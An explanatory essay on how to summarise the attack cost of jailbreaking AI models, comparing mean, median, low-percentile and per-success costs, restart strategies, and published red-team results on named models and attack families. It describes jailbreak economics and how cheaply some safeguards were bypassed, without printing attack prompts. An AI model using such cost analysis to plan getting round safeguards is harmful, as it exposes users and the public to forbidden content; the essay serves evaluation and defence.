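# Average or worst-case attack cost as the measure of AI model robustness

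## Attack cost and why it has to be summarised

The robustness of an AI model is how well its safeguards hold up against deliberate attack. Evaluators measure it by attacking the same model many times and recording the attack cost of each success, in money, messages sent or hours of an expert's time. These costs vary widely even for one model, so a regulator or customer who wants to compare two models needs a single figure for each. The average is the natural first choice. The alternative is a figure from the low end of the range, on the grounds that attackers look for the easiest way in. The two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite order.

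### Breaking a model, and at what price

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers want them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A safeguard is any technical measure that serves this purpose. Developers commonly train the model itself to refuse, and also run a second program that reads the conversation and blocks harmful output before the user sees it. An attack is an attempt to get the forbidden answer anyway. A jailbreak is an attack that succeeds, and a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

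Asking whether an AI model can be broken does little to distinguish one model from another, because the answer is almost always yes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) similarly reports that developers across the field put up significant safeguards and researchers consistently find ways round them. The effort required varies much more. The institute's expert needed 10 minutes and an already public weakness to break one model, but over 7 hours and a newly invented attack to break another released six months later. A yes-or-no test would score these two models the same, although the second took about forty times as long to break.

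Automated attacks show the same pattern. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) runs in rounds until the model complies. It eventually succeeded on every request against every model tested, so the success rate can't distinguish the models. The average number of rounds was 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 55.35 for Gemma-7B, two models of about the same size.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report a test that FAR.AI ran on flagship models with 1,500 prepared attacks. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even that result is most useful as a price, and FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports it as no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The testers left out attacks that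 adapt to the target's replies, which cost more and do better against the strongest models. A test with a finite budget can only show that the methods it tried failed at that budget.

### The work factor

Security engineers have long measured how hard a system is to break by its work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to break it. Cryptographers had the idea by the 1940s. In principle anyone can solve an ordinary cipher by trying every key, so they rated a cipher by the average hours of work needed to recover its key. They also told designers to make the enemy's minimum work as large as possible. The two measures were compatible because the average was taken over messages and keys, which are a matter of luck, while the minimum was taken over methods of attack, which the enemy chooses.

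By the 1970s, designers of computer systems were making the same comparison between the cost of breaking in and the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That is respectable protection against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. The designers also saw that the method doesn't always work, because much computer protection fails through an error in how it was built, and nobody can calculate beforehand how long an attacker will take to find the error.

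Most AI model safeguards have no list of keys to count, so the only way to learn the work factor is to attack the model and keep records. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing so, using the example of two hypothetical models. One complies with a harmful request at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the usual score is 100% for both.

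### Trials, costs and the cost curve

An attack trial is one independent attempt to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. It ends when the attempt succeeds or a budget runs out. The attack cost is what the trial uses before it succeeds. Evaluators measure it in four units, none of which is satisfactory.

Queries, the messages that an attacker sends to the model, are the easiest to count, but they are a poor way to compare different attacks, because a step of one attack may need a single run of the model and a step of another more than a hundred. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count computation in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. This count does not depend on the make of chip, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy or money. They acknowledge that it omits memory limits, delays, and how far an attacker can run the work in parallel.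 It also omits human ingenuity, and calculating it requires the size of the model, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

A dollar figure can combine machine time and wages, and it can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. But prices change, and the total depends on what the attacker already owns. The dollar figures of Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's own tools. They warn that for anyone else, the figures are a way to compare models, not absolute prices. Expert hours come closest to capturing the labour of inventing something new, but they depend heavily on which expert does the work and on what other people have already published. The 10 minutes above, for example, exclude the time someone spent discovering the public weakness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's attack work, Xander Davies uses time throughout and calls it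 "a pretty rough metric".

Whatever the unit, most evaluations still report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that succeed within a stated budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives the usual formula for a test that attacks each of m forbidden requests once as ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) / m, where Sᵢ is 1 if the attack on request i succeeds and 0 otherwise. A success adds one to the sum whether it comes on the first query or the last one the budget allows. The paper proposes reducing the credit for each success according to the number of extra queries it took. The result is still a single score, so a model that is rarely broken but takes few queries when it is can score the same as one that is broken often but takes many.

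An attack success rate (ASR) means very little without the attack's budget. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that the literature mixes up success rates for a single try with success rates for many tries, where one success is enough. They also ran one standard attack on one model under several reasonable technical set-ups and got success rates from 71% to 85%.

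An evaluator can avoid losing information by reporting the success rate at every budget. This is the cost curve, F(c), the share of trials that succeed at cost c or less. Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials with a budget of $100 each. Eight succeed, at costs of $3, $12, $15, $22, $40, $41, $75 and $90. The other two reach $100 without success, so the evaluator knows only that their costs exceed $100.

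| Cost c | Trials that succeed at cost c or less | F(c) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| $20 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| $50 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| $100 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

Each row of the table gives the ASR at one budget. An evaluator with $100 to spend would report 80% for this model, one with $20 would report 30%, and both would be correct. The curve can also be used to find the cost at which a given share of trials succeeds. Half of the trials succeed within $40, so $40 is the median cost. The low tail is the bottom of the curve, where the first few successes lie.

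With ten trials the curve is very rough, because each point on it is a proportion subject to sampling error. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 42% and 58%. Most points on most published curves are based on fewer successes than that.

The curves of two real models can cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a curve similar to F(c), with average computation per request on the horizontal axis, for a small model called Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. Under one of their three attacks, the original is harder to break when the attacker uses little computation. With more computation the order reverses, and by the tenth query the attack has succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. Judged only by ASR at ten queries, the extra training looks like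 a plain improvement, but it made the model easier to break for an attacker using little computation.

### Two models that change places

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difficulty. Model A costs between $80 and $120 to break, with every amount in that range equally likely. Model B costs $1 to break in 2% of trials and $200 in the other 98%.

| Statistic | Model A | Model B | More robust |
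|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $100 | $196 | B |
| Median cost | $100 | $200 | B |
| 5th percentile | $82 | $200 | B |
| 1st percentile | $80.40 | $1 | A |
| Cheapest of 100 trials | about $80 | $1, with 87% probability | A, usually |

The mean for B is 0.02 × $1 + 0.98 × $200, or $196.02, so the cheap breaks lower it by less than $4. The 5th percentile is the cost within which 5% of trials succeed. For A it is $82. For B it is still $200, because the cheap breaks make up only 2% of trials, but B's 1st percentile is $1.

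The last row depends on luck. The chance that a hundred trials on B include no cheap break is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In that case, the evaluator sees a hundred costs of $200 and no sign that cheap breaks exist.

The cost curves of the two models cross at $80.80. Below that sum B is the weaker model, since an attacker with $50 has no chance against A and a 2% chance in each trial against B. Above it A is weaker, since $150 breaks A every time but breaks B in only 2% of single trials. The ranking therefore depends on which part of the cost distribution the robustness figure comes from. B is more robust at the median. In the low tail the choice of percentile matters, as B is still more robust at the 5th percentile but A is more robust at the 1st.

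The worst-case attack cost is the lowest one, not the highest as with most costs, because the defender wants the attacker's cost to be high.

### Where the spread comes from

Which statistic to trust depends on who is attacking and on what the 2% in model B consists of. That 2% could arise in four ways, and the same table of statistics would mean something different in each.

The variation in cost between trials could be due to chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, and so do many attack programs, so the same attack on the same request can fail now and work a minute later. If chance is the only cause, every attacker has a 2% chance of a low-cost break in each trial, and a persistent attacker can exploit this by restarting, that is, by dropping an unpromising trial early and beginning a new one. The statistics then have their textbook meaning. The mean is the long-run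 cost per break for an attacker who completes every trial, and a percentile corresponds to a probability that is the same for each new trial.

Or the 2% could be two requests in every hundred on which the safeguards do not work. Persistence then does not help an attacker who needs an answer to one of the other ninety-eight, because the price stays at $200 however often he tries. Differences between requests are large in practice. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the cost of attacking the safety-trained Qwen model varied roughly fivefold between categories of harm, with cybercrime the lowest and harassment the highest. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, the hardest request on one model took 926 rounds, so a test with a small fixed limit would have listed such requests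 as safe.

When attack cost varies this way across topics, a percentile describes a share of topics, and the mean depends on the evaluator's mix of topics. A test set with more biology would make Davies's model look stronger. The low tail also needs careful reading, because it matters a good deal whether the request that succeeds for $1 is for an insult or a pathogen.

The third possibility is that two attack strategies in a hundred succeed with little effort. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when testers made them directly, and with as many as 99.4% under one simple strategy. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a smaller gap between two attacks on a model with no safety training. Both attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, but one needed 6.4 times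 as much computation as the other to succeed on half of them.

An average over strategies is hard to defend. Attackers don't choose strategies at random, and the weights in the average reflect only what the evaluator chose to include. Adding twenty hopeless strategies to the test raises the mean cost without changing the model. An attacker can choose the cheapest strategy, so its cost is the one that matters, as the old cryptographers held. Once the $1 strategy becomes public, the attack costs everyone $1 and the 2% no longer matters. That minimum may not last, however, because companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

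Lastly, the 2% could be the share of attackers with the skill to break B for $1. Results from Timm and colleagues give an idea of how much skill matters. A program combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and 63 of these (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. One experienced tester put together 500 attacks from the same techniques, and 385 of them (77%) were universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tester's share was 46% and the program's was under 2%. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a comparable attack than the 7 hours its expert took.

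When attack cost varies between people, a percentile represents a share of attackers. An unskilled attacker cannot join the 2% with the lowest costs by trying again, so the low tail overstates the danger from any one amateur. But 2% of a large crowd is a lot of people. The mean describes the average attacker only if the testers resemble the attackers, and evaluators hire experts. An expert can also narrow the skill gap by publishing an attack, which gives less skilled attackers another strategy to try.

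Most sets of trials mix several of these sources, and the design of the test determines whether they can be separated afterwards. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* runs each attack once per request. If 2% of such trials succeed at low cost, the data are not enough to tell whether the model is weak on those requests or the attacker was lucky. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each combination of model, attack and request set ten times with different random starting points. If an attack on a request succeeds at low cost in all ten runs, the safeguards have a weakness there, whereas a single low-cost success looks much more like luck.

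## Mean cost and expected cost per success

Mean cost is the arithmetic average of attack cost over trials. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all trials, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The two are equal if every trial runs until it succeeds, but they differ once the evaluator sets a budget, as most evaluators do.

In the earlier example of ten trials with a budget of $100 each, eight succeeded at a total cost of $298 and two used up their $100 without success, so the evaluator spent $498. The successful trials cost $37.25 on average, while the expected cost per success is $498 divided by 8, or $62.25. An attacker can't count on paying only $37.25 per success, because nobody knows beforehand which trials will fail.

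The mean cost is harder to determine because the two failures are censored trials, whose full costs are unknown. If both would have succeeded at $150, the mean is $59.80. If both needed $1,000, it is $229.80, and if either could never succeed, it is infinite. Expected cost per success can be calculated without guessing those costs, because it assumes an attacker who gives up at $100, as the evaluator did.

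### The price of one success

Suppose each run costs k and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let N be the expected number of runs up to and including the first success. The first run fails with probability 1 − p, and the attacker then needs N more runs on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and the expected cost per success is k/p. Over a long campaign, n runs cost nk and produce about np successes, which again gives about k/p per success. If the cost of a run varies, k is its average.

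Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Cost-of-Pass* to calculate the price of a correct answer from a language model. When p is zero, the price is infinite, which they consider the right way to mark a task as infeasible.

In security, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, makes the case for expected cost per success. Its article *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that at $1 a run, a model with a 1% success rate costs about $100 per success, which many criminals can afford, even though the low rate makes the model seem incapable. The article gives results for one leading model on two challenges.

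| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Average successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The last column divides the cost per run by the success rate, so $3.81 / 0.017 gives $224 and $40.18 / 0.0416 gives $965. Both figures are the cost of succeeding at a cyber task with an AI model as the attacker's tool. Nobody is attacking the model's safeguards here, but the calculation would be the same if they were. The table also shows that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a lower cost per success, since the network challenge succeeds more often but costs over four times as much per success.

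A successful run is cheaper than an average one because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues to the step limit. The limit was 100 steps for the encryption challenge and 1,000 for the network challenge. Irregular acknowledges that this accounts for part of the difference in cost, so some of the $965 depends on the limit the evaluator chose.

The $224 is an average, and an attacker who budgets exactly that much may well fail. It pays for 58 runs, and there is a 37% chance (0.983^58) that all of them fail. The attacker has an even chance of success by the 41st run, at $156, but needs 175 runs and $667 for a 95% chance. Estimates like this can also be based on very few successes. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, a second success would have roughly halved the $965.

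Irregular describes several limits of the metric. Like other dollar figures, it depends on the attacker's tools and goes out of date. A task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests also reporting the quantity of text processed. Live targets have monitoring and active defences that test environments often lack, and these affect both the likelihood and the cost of success. If nobody has solved a task, the evaluator should state how much was spent on trying, because failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of difficulty than failure after spending $2. These points apply equally to attacks on safeguards.

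### The argument for the mean

As a measure of robustness, expected cost per success has an economic argument behind it:

1. The attacker repeats the attack many times.
2. He pays for the failures as well as the successes.
3. Every success is worth the same to him.
4. He has no binding budget.
5. So his total bill is close to the number of successes times k/p, and he attacks if a success is worth more than k/p.

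The conclusion follows from the premises, and a defender facing an attacker who fits them should try to raise k/p. How many attackers fit them is a separate question.

The average cost per success predicts an attacker's total cost more accurately when he needs many successes. If p is small, the actual cost of n successes typically differs from the expected cost by about 1/√n of the expected amount, which is 10% for a hundred successes and 100% for one. Irregular considers attackers who try many systems, or the same system many times, and have little to fear from failure. Some attackers of AI models fit this description, but an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak needs to find it only once. The formula also assumes that attempts fail by chance, not because the model always refuses the request.

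Attackers generally pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched the operating system OpenBSD for security flaws in a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". The number of successes can also be debatable, since the thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. If only the most serious flaw counts, a success cost nearly $20,000, whereas with 40 findings it cost at most $500.

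An attacker can reduce the number of failures by choosing targets well. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic's fellows programme, tested AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They used simple filters to narrow 9.4 million contracts to 2,849 recent ones, then ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each in simulation, at an average of $1.22 a run. The agent found exploitable flaws in two contracts for a total of $3,476, an average of $1,738 per success. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. The researchers expect that attackers could avoid many of these with better filters, so they call their costs a rough upper bound.

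A failed attempt may also do more than waste the attacker's money. Irregular excludes skilled state groups attacking one particular live system from its argument, because a failure there may alert the defender or permanently close the route. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* makes a similar point about AI models, where every further query gives the developer's monitoring another chance to notice the attack. Its cost-discounted success rate gives each successful trial a score of 1 − c(K/N)², where K is the number of queries after the first, N is the largest K the test allows, and c is 0.2. A success scores 1 on the first query, 0.95 halfway through the allowance, and 0.8 on the last query. Failures score 0, and the model's result is the average over all requests.

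This discount is mild, and for one of the paper's three attacks it adds no information. That attack always used its full 20 steps, so the discount cut every model's rate by a fifth, from 60% to 48% for the weakest model, and could not change the models' order. The penalty also depends on the share of the allowance that the attacker uses, whereas the risk of detection depends on the number of queries. If monitoring caught 1% of queries, an attack of 20 queries would go unnoticed 82% of the time and an attack of 250 queries only 8% of the time, but both would score 0.8 if they succeeded on the last permitted query.

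The discounted rate also doesn't determine the expected number of queries per success. If each trial allows 20 queries, a model that always breaks on the last query scores 80%, and so does a model that breaks on the first query in 80% of trials and resists all 20 queries in the rest. Counting the queries used in failed trials, a success takes an average of 20 queries against the first model and 6 against the second.

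The premise that all successes have equal value fits poorly with the one case where researchers could price them. The two flaws that GPT-5 found were worth $1,847 on average, for an average net profit of $109, according to Xiao and colleagues. But one was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, less than the average cost of finding a flaw. Values differed far more among flaws that real attackers had already exploited. AI agents reproduced 19 of the more recent ones, and two of these accounted for 92% of the money. An attacker in such a market is paying for a chance at a rare large payoff, so the average cost of a success is little help in deciding whether to attack. Answers from an AI model have no market price, but their value surely varies at least as much.

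The last premise, an unlimited budget, is false for most small attackers. An attacker with $100 cannot afford the $224 that a success costs on average in Irregular's encryption challenge, but can pay for 26 runs, which give a 36% chance of success. The most useful figure for this attacker is the success rate at $100, which is one point on the cost curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares AI security agents at fixed levels of cost, whereas the usual practice is to measure peak ability under a generous budget.

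The argument therefore works for a well-funded attacker who needs many similar successes and loses only money when an attempt fails. Such attackers exist, and Irregular is right that a low success rate gives little protection against them. But the mean can misrepresent a model's robustness even for these attackers.

### Expensive trials and mixed targets

A few extreme values can dominate a mean. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, the mean number of rounds was above the median for all 40 models. One model had a median of 2 rounds but a mean of 16.90. Its hardest request took 926 rounds, more than half of the model's total across the 100 requests in the test.

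The mean is still the right basis for a budget for someone who needs every answer, but it is a poor measure of robustness because it can rise sharply when only the hardest request becomes harder to break. Suppose that nine requests cost $1 each to break and a tenth costs $91, for a mean of $10. If extra safety training raises the cost of the tenth to $991 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean rises to $100. By that measure the model is ten times as robust, even though nine of the ten requests still cost $1 each to break.

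Expected cost per success has a different weakness. When targets vary in difficulty, the result depends on how the evaluator combines their costs. Suppose that a run costs $1 and succeeds 50% of the time on an easy request and 1% of the time on a hard one. A success costs $2 on average for the easy request and $100 for the hard one, so the average of the two costs is $51. If the evaluator instead makes 100 runs on each request and pools the results, $200 buys about 51 successes at $3.92 each, nearly all of them on the easy request.

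Both calculations are correct. The $51 is the average cost for an attacker who needs a particular one of the two answers and cannot choose which. The $3.92 is the expected cost for an attacker who divides his effort evenly and doesn't care which answer he gets. That attacker would do better to try only the easy request and pay $2. Adding a third request that never succeeds would make the average cost infinite but raise the pooled figure only to $5.88.

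The pooled figure also depends on when the evaluator stops. If he works on each request until it succeeds once, he spends about $102 on two successes, so the pooled figure is $51 as well. This is 13 times the earlier pooled figure, although the models, requests and formula are the same. A published cost per success is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how he divided the runs among the requests.

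Published work uses both methods. Xiao and colleagues pool their results, and they had little choice because they had only one run per contract. Erol and colleagues calculate a price for each problem and then average the prices. They avoid infinite prices by including a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, so that no problem costs more than the expert's fee. An evaluator of safeguards could similarly cap the price of a forbidden answer at what the attacker would pay to get it by other means.

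### Restarts

Mean cost is what an attacker pays per trial, on average, if he finishes every trial he starts. That would be a mistake against model B, which breaks for $1 in 2% of trials and for $200 in the rest. Once he has spent $1 without success, he knows the current trial will cost another $199, while a new one costs $196 on average. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the general test: restarting can lower the expected cost if, at some point, the expected remaining cost of the current trial exceeds the expected cost of a new one.

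If the attacker stops every try at $1, k is $1 and p is 2%, so a success costs him $50 on average. Model A costs between $80 and $120 to break, and restarting only makes it more expensive. Stopping each try at $100, for example, would raise the expected cost from $100 to $190. B is nearly twice as robust as A by mean cost, $196 against $100, but an attacker who restarts can break B for half of A's average cost. With only $50 to spend, he has a 64% chance of breaking B and no chance of breaking A.

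The theory of restarts comes from computer science, where some programs always give a correct answer but take a random time to find it. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that, for someone who knows how the running times are distributed, the best plan is to stop every try at the same cutoff. Scaman (2023), in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*, gives the expected cost of that plan as the smallest value, over all cutoffs a, of

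E[min(T, a)] / P(T ≤ a).

Here T is the cost of a trial that runs to its end. The numerator is the average spending per trial if no trial may go beyond a, and the denominator is the share of trials that succeed by then, which is F(a) on the cost curve. The fraction is the expected cost per success when a is the budget for each trial. An evaluator who has recorded the cost of each success can calculate it for any cutoff up to the budget of the test. The results for the ten trials above are as follows.

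| Cutoff | Total spending | Successes | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $30 | 1 | $30.00 |
| $15 | $135 | 3 | $45.00 |
| $20 | $170 | 3 | $56.67 |
| $41 | $297 | 6 | $49.50 |
| $100 | $498 | 8 | $62.25 |

The $30 figure is unreliable because it comes from only one success. Still, the same ten trials give prices that differ by a factor of two, and the highest is the $62.25 that the evaluator would naturally report.

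Irregular's network challenge probably has this problem too. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, so at most half of them can have cost more than $14.30. An attacker who stopped every run at $14.30 would keep at least half of the successes, or 2.08% of all runs, and would pay at most $14.30 / 0.0208, or $688, per success, well below the reported $965. If every success cost at most $10, an attacker who stopped runs at $10 would pay at most $240 per success.

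An attacker seldom knows the cost curve in advance and so has to guess where to set the cutoff. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) warns that a badly chosen restart strategy can be much worse than never restarting. An attacker who stops each trial against B at $150 abandons the expensive ones after paying three quarters of their price, which raises the expected cost per success to about $7,350. Against A, an attacker with any cutoff below $80 never succeeds.

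Someone who knows nothing about the curve can use a safer schedule. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found one whose expected cost is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, although the guarantee includes a constant of 192. Scaman describes a simpler one that raises the cutoff by a third each time. Its expected cost is at most eight times the median, however high the cost of the worst trials.

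Scaman also relates the cost of the best restart plan to percentiles. Dividing the cost within which a given share of trials succeeds by that share gives an upper bound on the plan's cost, and the smallest such bound is at most twice that cost. For B, 2% of trials succeed within $1, which gives $50. The cost of the other 98% doesn't affect this figure. If they cost $2,000 each instead of $200, B's mean would rise to $1,960, but an attacker who restarts would still pay $50.

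The $50 figure is meaningful only if B's cheap breaks are due to chance rather than a few weak requests, and if starting again is nearly free. If every new try costs an extra $1 to set up, a success against B costs $100, about the same as against A. At $3 a try, the attacker gains nothing by restarting. A developer can therefore take away much of the attacker's advantage without changing the model by making new attempts expensive, for instance by closing the accounts of people who make suspicious requests.

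Adversarial Cost to Exploit, a commercial benchmark launched by the AI security vendor Fabraix in April 2026, has a mean as its headline figure. It measures how much an automated attacker spends on model usage to breach an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The launch post, *ACE* by zachdotai (2026), reports a test of six cheap models in identical set-ups. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean cost at $10.21, followed by GPT-5.4 Nano at $1.15, and the other four were below $1. The post describes the benchmark as early work and says that pricing attacks makes it possible to analyse when they are economically rational.

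The mean alone is not enough to work out an attacker's expected cost per success. A mean of $10.21 could come from trials that all cost about $10, or from a model that breaks for $1 in nine trials out of ten and for about $93 in the tenth. In the second case, an attacker who stopped each try at $1 would pay $1.11 per success on average, slightly less than the mean cost for GPT-5.4 Nano.

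## Median and low-percentile cost

Half of trials succeed within the median cost, and a small stated share, such as 1% or 5%, succeeds within a low-percentile cost. Both are points on the cost curve, where the qth percentile is the smallest cost c at which F(c) reaches q%. For the ten trials with a budget of $100 each, the 10th percentile is $3, the 30th is $15 and the median is $40.

The two censored trials make the mean very uncertain, but they don't affect the median. The fifth-cheapest success cost $40 whether those trials would have needed $150 or a million dollars. Because 80% of the trials succeeded, the evaluator can state any percentile up to the 80th, but he knows only that the 90th is above $100.

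### Percentiles and success rates

"5% of trials succeed within $10" and "the 5th percentile of attack cost is $10" describe the same point on the cost curve. An evaluator can choose a budget and report the share of trials that succeed within it, or choose the share and report the budget needed to reach it.

A success rate at one budget gives only an upper limit on the matching percentile, which can be much lower where the curve is flat. In the ten trials, 30% succeed within $20, but the 30th percentile is $15 because no trial succeeded between those two amounts. The gap is much wider for model B, which breaks for $1 in 2% of trials and for $200 in the rest. Its success rate at $150 is 2%, but its 2nd percentile is $1. Someone who hears that 2% of attacks on B succeed within $150 may well assume that those attacks cost most of the $150.

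### What the median leaves out

Among the cheapest half of the trials, only the most expensive one affects the median. If the four cheapest successes had cost one cent each, instead of $3, $12, $15 and $22, the median would still be $40. Statisticians like this property when a few faulty readings might spoil an average, but the cheap trials in a robustness test are valid results, and they are the ones an attacker would most like to find.

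The median is a fine description of typical effort, and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* recommends it for that purpose. In that paper's test, the median was in single digits of rounds for 31 of the 40 models, so many of them tie or nearly tie. One model had a median of one round, although its hardest request took 316. The low percentiles add nothing for a model that weak, since an attack can't take less than one round.

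A low percentile reflects the cheap attacks, as a measure of robustness should, but the result can depend heavily on which percentile the evaluator chooses. Suppose that 6% of trials on a model succeed for $1 and the rest cost $200. The 5th percentile is $1. If the developer fixes a third of the cheap breaks, 4% remain and the 5th percentile jumps to $200. Reported robustness rises 200-fold, although an attacker's chance of a cheap break on any one try falls only from 6% to 4%. A developer who knows the percentile in advance could fix just enough cheap breaks to produce this jump.

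The choice of percentile therefore needs a reason from outside the data. Reliability engineers often quote B10 life, the time by which 10% of units fail, but nothing about AI models makes 10% the right share. It is better to base the percentile on how many serious attempts the defender expects and how many successful attacks the defender could tolerate. If a thousand attackers each make one attempt and spend up to the 1st-percentile cost, about ten of them will succeed. A defender who couldn't accept even one success would have to look well below the 0.1th percentile, and lower still if attackers can try again. But very low percentiles take many trials to measure.

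### Compute to 50% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to apply such a measure to language models. They tested ten small models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100 requests). Each attack could make up to ten queries per request.

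The researchers used three families of attack. A gradient attack relies on the model's internal calculations, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. In a rewriting attack, a second language model rewords the request after each refusal. A template attack inserts the request into ready-made text. The researchers used all three families on nine of the ten models, but on the tenth, Qwen3-8B, they used only gradient attacks prepared on a different model.

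Their main measure is called compute to 50% risk. The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each limit on the number of queries, find the share of trials that succeed within it.
2. Take the smallest limit at which that share reaches half.
3. Average the computation that all trials used up to that limit, counting each successful trial only as far as its success.

If the share never reaches half within ten queries, the measure is infinite.

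The "cost to 50% risk" is the mean cost per trial when unsuccessful trials are stopped at the median cost of success. In the ten trials with dollar costs, half succeed within $40. If the rest stop at that point, the five successes cost $92 in total and the other five trials cost $40 each, for a total of $292. The "cost to 50% risk" is therefore $29.20 per trial, compared with a median of $40.

In a calculation like this one, the hybrid always lies between half the median and the median, because at least half of the trials cost the full $40. So cheap breaks can lower the hybrid, but not by much. If the four cheapest successes had cost one cent each, it would have fallen from $29.20 to $24.

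Unlike the median, the hybrid can be used to estimate the cost per success. An attacker who abandons each unsuccessful trial at $40 spends an average of $29.20 per trial and succeeds in half of them, which comes to $58.40 per success. Similarly, doubling a published figure for compute to 50% risk gives roughly the computation per success for an attacker who stops at the same cutoff, provided the success rate there is close to half.

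The choice of 50% is harder to defend, and Ehghaghi and colleagues say that the threshold can change with the use. The choice matters a lot for one version of Tulu 3, an openly published model, saved after it was trained on example answers. Within ten queries, the template attack succeeded on 50% of HarmBench requests, the rewriting attack on 42% and the gradient attack on 31%. Compute to 50% risk was 52.4 trillion operations (TFLOPs) for the template attack and infinite for the other two. A slightly lower success rate would have made the template attack's figure infinite too, while a 30% threshold would have made all three finite.

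The researchers treated Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed model, whose internal workings the attacker can't see, and prepared their gradient attacks on a much smaller open model. These attacks succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Compute to 50% risk was still infinite on both, the same score a model would get if no attack ever broke it. A 5th-percentile cost would have been finite on both.

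### The cheapest attack family

The results for Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version, on HarmBench, show how far a ranking can depend on the attack.

| Attack family | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | Success in ten queries, original | Success in ten queries, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 98% | 75% |
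| Template | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made the model harder to break with rewriting and templates but easier to break with the gradient attack, as measured by the compute needed to reach 50% risk. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used hostile requests in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces text that looks nothing like them.

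The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench. Under any one attack, the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of requests, with rank correlations of 0.98 or more (1 is perfect agreement). Some of that agreement is automatic because the two sets share some requests. Changing the attack, however, reversed the order of these two models.

An evaluator who wants one figure per model has to combine the figures for the three attack families. Averaging them would make the original Qwen3-4B infinitely robust, because one of its three figures is infinite. An attacker who can choose among the families will use the one that needs the least compute, which is the template attack for both versions. Against such an attacker, the safety training raised the compute needed from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or 16%.

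Average attack cost can mislead even when every figure is finite. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed rose from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs for the gradient attack, from 15.5 to 38.9 for the rewriting attack, and from 8.2 to 22.8 for the template attack. The average rose more than tenfold, while the lowest figure rose only 2.8-fold. The gradient attack accounted for about nine tenths of the increase in the average, but an attacker trying to save compute would drop it first because it already required the most.

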